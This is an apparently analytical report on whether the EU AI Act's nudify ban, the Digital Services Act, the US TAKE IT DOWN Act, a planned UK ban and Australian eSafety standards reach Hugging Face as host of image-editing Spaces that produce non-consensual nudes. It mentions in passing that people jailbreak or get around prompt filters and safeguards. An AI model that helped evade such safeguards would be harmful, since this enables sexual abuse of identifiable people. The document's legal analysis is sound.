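Still, small obstacles seem to matter. The people who post requests on the 4chan board generally can't make the images themselves, according to Cui and colleagues, and they wait for someone who can, although websites that need no skill are easy to find online. Some people who now use a free Space would presumably give up if it disappeared and nothing equally convenient replaced it. No published study appears to have followed what users do after a host removes a Space, so the number is unknown.

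## What the law requires of a host

Most laws on fake nudes regulate the people who make or share the pictures, or the companies that build the tools. The EU's new ban on nudify systems took effect on 2 December 2026. It probably applies to the people who create Spaces, and to Hugging Face only for the Spaces it builds itself. Another EU law gives Hugging Face reason to act once it knows about illegal content, and Australia has rules for sites that distribute AI models. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to such a site, so what they require of a host has to be judged mostly from their wording.

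| Law | Position on 6 December 2026 | Does it reach a host of other people's tools? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on nudify systems | Applies since 2 December | Probably not directly | National authorities, in some cases the EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | Applies | Yes, mainly once the host knows of illegal content | National regulators, plus the European Commission for the largest services |
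| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal duty applies since May | Only for images published on the site | Federal Trade Commission |
| UK ban on nudify tools | Planned for 2026, current status uncertain | Depends on the final wording | Depends on the final wording |
| Australian online safety standard | Applies since December 2024 | Yes, for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | eSafety Commissioner |

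### The EU's ban on nudify systems

The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament gave final approval on 16 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Bouchaud and Semenzin were out of date when they wrote four days later that the Council of the EU still had to adopt it. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but the ban started on 2 December, as planned.

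The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* describes the ban as conditional. Supplying such a system is illegal only if making this material is its intended purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification.

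A Space that advertises undressing people meets the first condition. Many ordinary photo editors probably meet the second, judging by AI Forensics' results. One success per model doesn't strictly show the outcome is reproducible, but an inspector could check in minutes by repeating the request.

The EU's ban applies to any AI system, including a Space, which combines a model with an interface. The AI Act treats a model on its own as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as an interface. A LoRA for making nudes of a particular actress is therefore probably outside the ban until somebody builds an app around it, even if its purpose is obvious. The Next Web was thus only partly right to argue that bans like this one miss Hugging Face because they aim at consumer apps with "a name and a download page".

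The ban is also narrower than Hugging Face's policy on sexual content. It doesn't apply to realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. It therefore wouldn't cover some of the requests AI Forensics received, which were for sexual poses with clothes on, or the removal of a woman's hijab. A service for making nudes of consenting adults can stay legal, but according to the regulation's introductory text, it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured.

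### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

Bouchaud and Semenzin said the ban covered systems without "reasonable safeguards". The final wording is stricter, requiring safeguards that are "reasonable and adequate" and "reliably prevent" the prohibited material. Providers must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European Union explains "reasonable" and "adequate" in recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a regulation. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on the specific system. A measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around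 the safeguards.

The law sets no required catch rate. Since Hugging Face already offers a small prompt filter, a Space author would struggle to argue that filtering was too expensive. It is less clear whether that filter would be enough, because it misses some abusive requests, especially disguised ones, and the recital explicitly mentions circumvention. An author who also scanned the output would have a much stronger case.

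In April 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks them. The final text partly reflects this position. When people get around the safeguards, the corrective steps a provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source. But this does not exempt open-source systems from the ban, and the AI Act's general exception for them does not cover prohibited practices.

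The CSAM clause does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defense. Recital 13 gives testing whether a system complies with the ban as an example. In a country with such a defense, a host might be able to test image editors for CSAM directly. The regulation does not create the defense, so anyone planning such a test would have to check national law.

### Provider, deployer or neither

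The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market, under the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the law with the changes marked. Being in New York therefore doesn't exempt Hugging Face, and whether the Act applies depends on the company's role.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the legal definitions, under which a provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, even for free. Hugging Face neither develops nor commissions the typical Space, and the page carries the author's username, so the author appears to be the provider of most Spaces.

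Hugging Face is probably the provider of the demos its own staff write and publish, at least until it transfers them to someone else. If one of those demos edits photographs of people, the company itself needs adequate safeguards.

Recital 12 covers what more could be expected of companies that are already providers if they keep "effective control" over a system through a platform or web interface. Hugging Face has this kind of control over Spaces on its own machines, but nothing in the recital makes a company a provider just for having it. A regulator who wanted to treat Hugging Face as one would have to argue that its web address, branding and free hardware amount to offering the app under its own name, which seems a stretch when the app's page carries its author's name.

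A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Hugging Face's hardware does the computing, but the visitor chooses the photograph and the request. Even if the company counted as a deployer, the ban on use applies only to deployers whose purpose in using the system is to make the prohibited material, and Hugging Face has no such purpose.

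Cooley notes that the AI Act also applies to importers and distributors. A distributor makes someone else's system available in the EU, which describes Hugging Face better than "provider" or "deployer" does. But the ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and placing on the market means the first supply in the EU, not later distribution. Recital 12 likewise sets out duties only for providers and deployers. The most natural reading is that Hugging Face is neither for other people's Spaces, and that the ban gives it no direct duty to filter or remove them.

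The definitions may also exempt many people. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that the ban targets users who create intimate images of real people, but someone who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home may not be a deployer, because the activity is personal. Placing a system on the market also requires a commercial activity, and a hobbyist who publishes a free Space could argue that there was none. Courts might reject both arguments, particularly since the ban's stated aim is to protect people from this abuse. If courts accepted them, an amateur's free Space could fall outside the ban even though a company's identical app would be illegal.

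The ban probably covers Spaces published before 2 December, even though they were first supplied before it applied. The regulation gives older systems extra time to comply with some of its other rules, but not with the ban. The duty to correct reported misuse also makes little sense unless it continues after launch.

National market surveillance authorities, which normally check that products are safe, enforce the ban in most cases. The EU's AI Office takes over if the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the app, or if the app is part of one of the largest online platforms. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. EU product-safety law also lets authorities order the removal of content from a website when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. An authority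 could use this power against Hugging Face without showing that the company broke the ban. Enforcement may start slowly, since the regulation mentions delays in setting up national authorities.

### Notices and liability under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries, including hosts. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content stored by a user if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly to remove or disable it after finding out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A host counts as knowing about the reported content if the report is clear enough for a careful host to recognize that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

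The DSA's definition of illegal content covers information connected with an illegal activity. Since 2 December, that could include a Space that breaches the AI Act's ban. If so, the two laws together would mean that if someone reported a Space built for undressing people, Hugging Face would have to disable it or risk losing its protection.

This would work less well for a general image editor, because its legality depends on whether its safeguards are adequate, and a host often can't judge that from a short complaint. A complaint would be much more persuasive if it included a repeatable test result. Losing the protection also doesn't by itself make a host liable. The victim or prosecutor would still need another law that made hosting the tool unlawful.

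Article 7 lets hosts look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith without losing their protection from liability. This addresses a worry companies sometimes have, that looking for illegal content will make them responsible for all of it. Hugging Face could therefore test the image editors it hosts and keep its protection, although it would have to act on any illegal Space it found.

The protection may not cover everything a Space does. Article 6 applies to information that a user provides and the host stores, which fits a model file well, but a Space running on Hugging Face's hardware also uses that hardware to produce new pictures. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that YouTube did not lose a similar protection merely by automatically indexing and recommending videos, so Hugging Face probably wouldn't lose its protection merely by ranking Spaces. That case did not involve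 a host generating the illegal material. Hugging Face could argue that the author's code and the visitor's request determine the picture, while a victim could argue that the company did more than store someone else's information.

The DSA's strictest rules apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reported that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August and gave OpenAI four months to comply. Hugging Face appears to be too small to qualify. Nvidia put Hugging Face's users at 18 million worldwide, but the DSA also counts visitors without accounts, so that figure isn't directly comparable to the threshold.

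The Commission can demand much more of very large platforms. On 26 January 2026, it opened an investigation of the social network X after people used Grok to make nude images of women and children. According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), the Commission relied on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Those articles would suit AI Forensics' complaint well because they concern a service's overall design and don't depend on someone reporting each tool, but they don't bind Hugging Face without a designation as a very large platform.

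### The French referral

By 30 July, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, had referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom, according to Loupia. Pharos is the French police service that takes reports from the public about illegal online content. Arcom is the media regulator and oversees the DSA in France. If Hugging Face's Paris office counts as its main establishment in the EU, Arcom would be the company's lead regulator under that law.

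The Commission responded publicly the same day. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission was examining the findings and had pointed to the DSA and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August. The nudify ban was not among those parts. The article's opening attributes the scrutiny to the research and doesn't mention El Haïry, so the Commission may have started looking before it received the referral.

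A few searches in early December found no outcome from Pharos or Arcom. Police inquiries are often confidential, and regulators can question a company without announcing it, so this doesn't show that either body dropped the matter. Pharos may also have had little evidence, because AI Forensics' decoys produced no images and didn't record who used them.

French and other European police will have another basis for acting against people who share fake nudes. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize making sexually explicit fakes of someone and then making them public without consent. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the offense requires both acts, so someone who uses a Space and keeps the result private would not commit it, though national law may go further.

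### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US federal law on this subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person pictured, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal requirements.

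The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. The Act's examples of such content include images, games and audio files but not AI models. But the list is open-ended, and almost everything on Hugging Face comes from users, so the company probably has to comply.

Hugging Face has to remove images, but not the tools that make them. It lets model creators show sample pictures on their pages, according to the letter from the Joint Economic Committee. If one of those samples were a fake nude of a real woman, she could demand that Hugging Face remove it within 48 hours. The model that made it and any Space that runs the model could stay online.

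Even the right to have the picture removed would be useless against Hugging Face for most victims of a Space, because the picture is usually not published there. The Space shows it to one visitor, who saves it and may send it to others through a messaging app. Hassan's question about reporting hosted tools concerns a broader kind of complaint than the Act requires a platform to accept.

A court would probably not read the Act to cover LoRAs, because Congress was writing about published pictures. A lawyer might argue otherwise, since US law defines a visual depiction to include computer data that can be converted into an image, and a LoRA trained to reproduce a named woman's body helps a computer produce such an image. But the LoRA contains no particular picture, and it needs a separate model and a prompt to produce anything.

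Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is another obstacle for victims who want to sue Hugging Face over a tool, because it generally protects websites from civil liability for content that other people provide. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers what a generative AI system produces, since the system helps create the content. The question is even more complicated for Hugging Face, because someone else wrote the app and another company may have trained the model. State laws aimed at nudify tools, such as Minnesota's, come closer to regulating the tools themselves, but Section 230 could also limit their use against a host.

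### The UK's planned ban

The UK government announced in December 2025 that it would make it illegal to create or supply nudify tools. In late July 2026, The Next Web reported that the UK planned to have a ban in place by the end of the year. It is uncertain whether the ban was in place by 6 December.

The effect on Hugging Face would depend on how the law defines "nudify tool" and "supply". If a nudify tool means software designed to undress people, general image editors would fall outside the ban, as they would under the first of the EU's two conditions alone. If supply includes hosting, Hugging Face could be liable for purpose-built tools. If the supplier must know what the tool is for, complaints and test results would again be important.

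The UK's Online Safety Act already applies to services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, said in November 2024 that this includes sites where users create AI chatbots for other users. A Space works similarly, so Hugging Face probably has duties under the Act to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it. But these duties concern content, and it isn't obvious that a general photo editor is illegal content just because someone can use it to make illegal images.

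### How Australia's regulator dealt with Hugging Face

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has dealt with Hugging Face directly. The Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sets binding rules for a wide range of websites, apps and storage services. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard* lists certain platforms that distribute generative AI models among the services covered, and gives 22 December 2024 as the start date. The Commissioner's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains that the standard is about the most harmful kinds of online material. It requires services to act against child sexual abuse and pro-terror material in particular.

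This standard applies directly to model distributors, so eSafety didn't have to decide whether Hugging Face was the provider of each tool. eSafety compared distributors' sites to app stores and called them "gatekeepers" of powerful models. It said Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children and survivors of abuse.

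The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety action prevents services 'nudifying' Australian school children* reported that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised compliance concerns. The new terms required all account holders to take steps to minimize the risk that people would misuse their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The page is undated, but Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* dates the page's main news, the withdrawal of three nudify services from Australia, to 27 November 2025.

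This almost certainly refers to the uploader clause in Hugging Face's content policy. The version that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 imposes the same duty for the same two kinds of material. "Pro-terror material" is the Australian regulator's term, and the clause uses the Australian spelling "minimise".

The dates fit less well, because the policy is dated 10 April 2025, more than seven months before the announcement. Hugging Face may have added the clause in April, after earlier discussions with eSafety, or added it later without changing the date. eSafety also referred to the company's terms of service, not its content policy, though people often use "terms of service" to mean all of a site's rules. Neither discrepancy gives much reason to doubt the connection. The claim that eSafety caused the change comes from eSafety itself, which has an interest in showing results, but the claim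 is specific and the clause exists.

This is a well-documented case of a regulator getting Hugging Face to change its rules worldwide. The change came before AI Forensics published anything, so it can't be part of the company's response to the July report.

The new clause has legal consequences for Hugging Face as well as for uploaders. eSafety said that if the company learns of a breach, through user reports or its own safety work, it must enforce its terms. If it doesn't, eSafety can take action, including seeking penalties of up to A$49.5 million (about US$32 million). A clear report about a model or Space could therefore require the company to act even if no illegal picture was published on the site.

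The July report may not have been such a notice, because the requests concerning minors went to the researchers' own Spaces and the model test used a picture of an adult. Still, an author who publishes an image editor with no safeguards would struggle to show that they had taken "appropriate steps". Hugging Face could use the clause to require a filter in such editors without writing a new rule.

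The clause does not protect adults. Another Australian code, the eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), lists "model distribution platform" as a category with its own duties, but it covers material such as pornography and self-harm content and does not specifically address consent. When it announced Hugging Face's change, eSafety said it was also working with the Australian government on reforms to restrict access to nudify tools.
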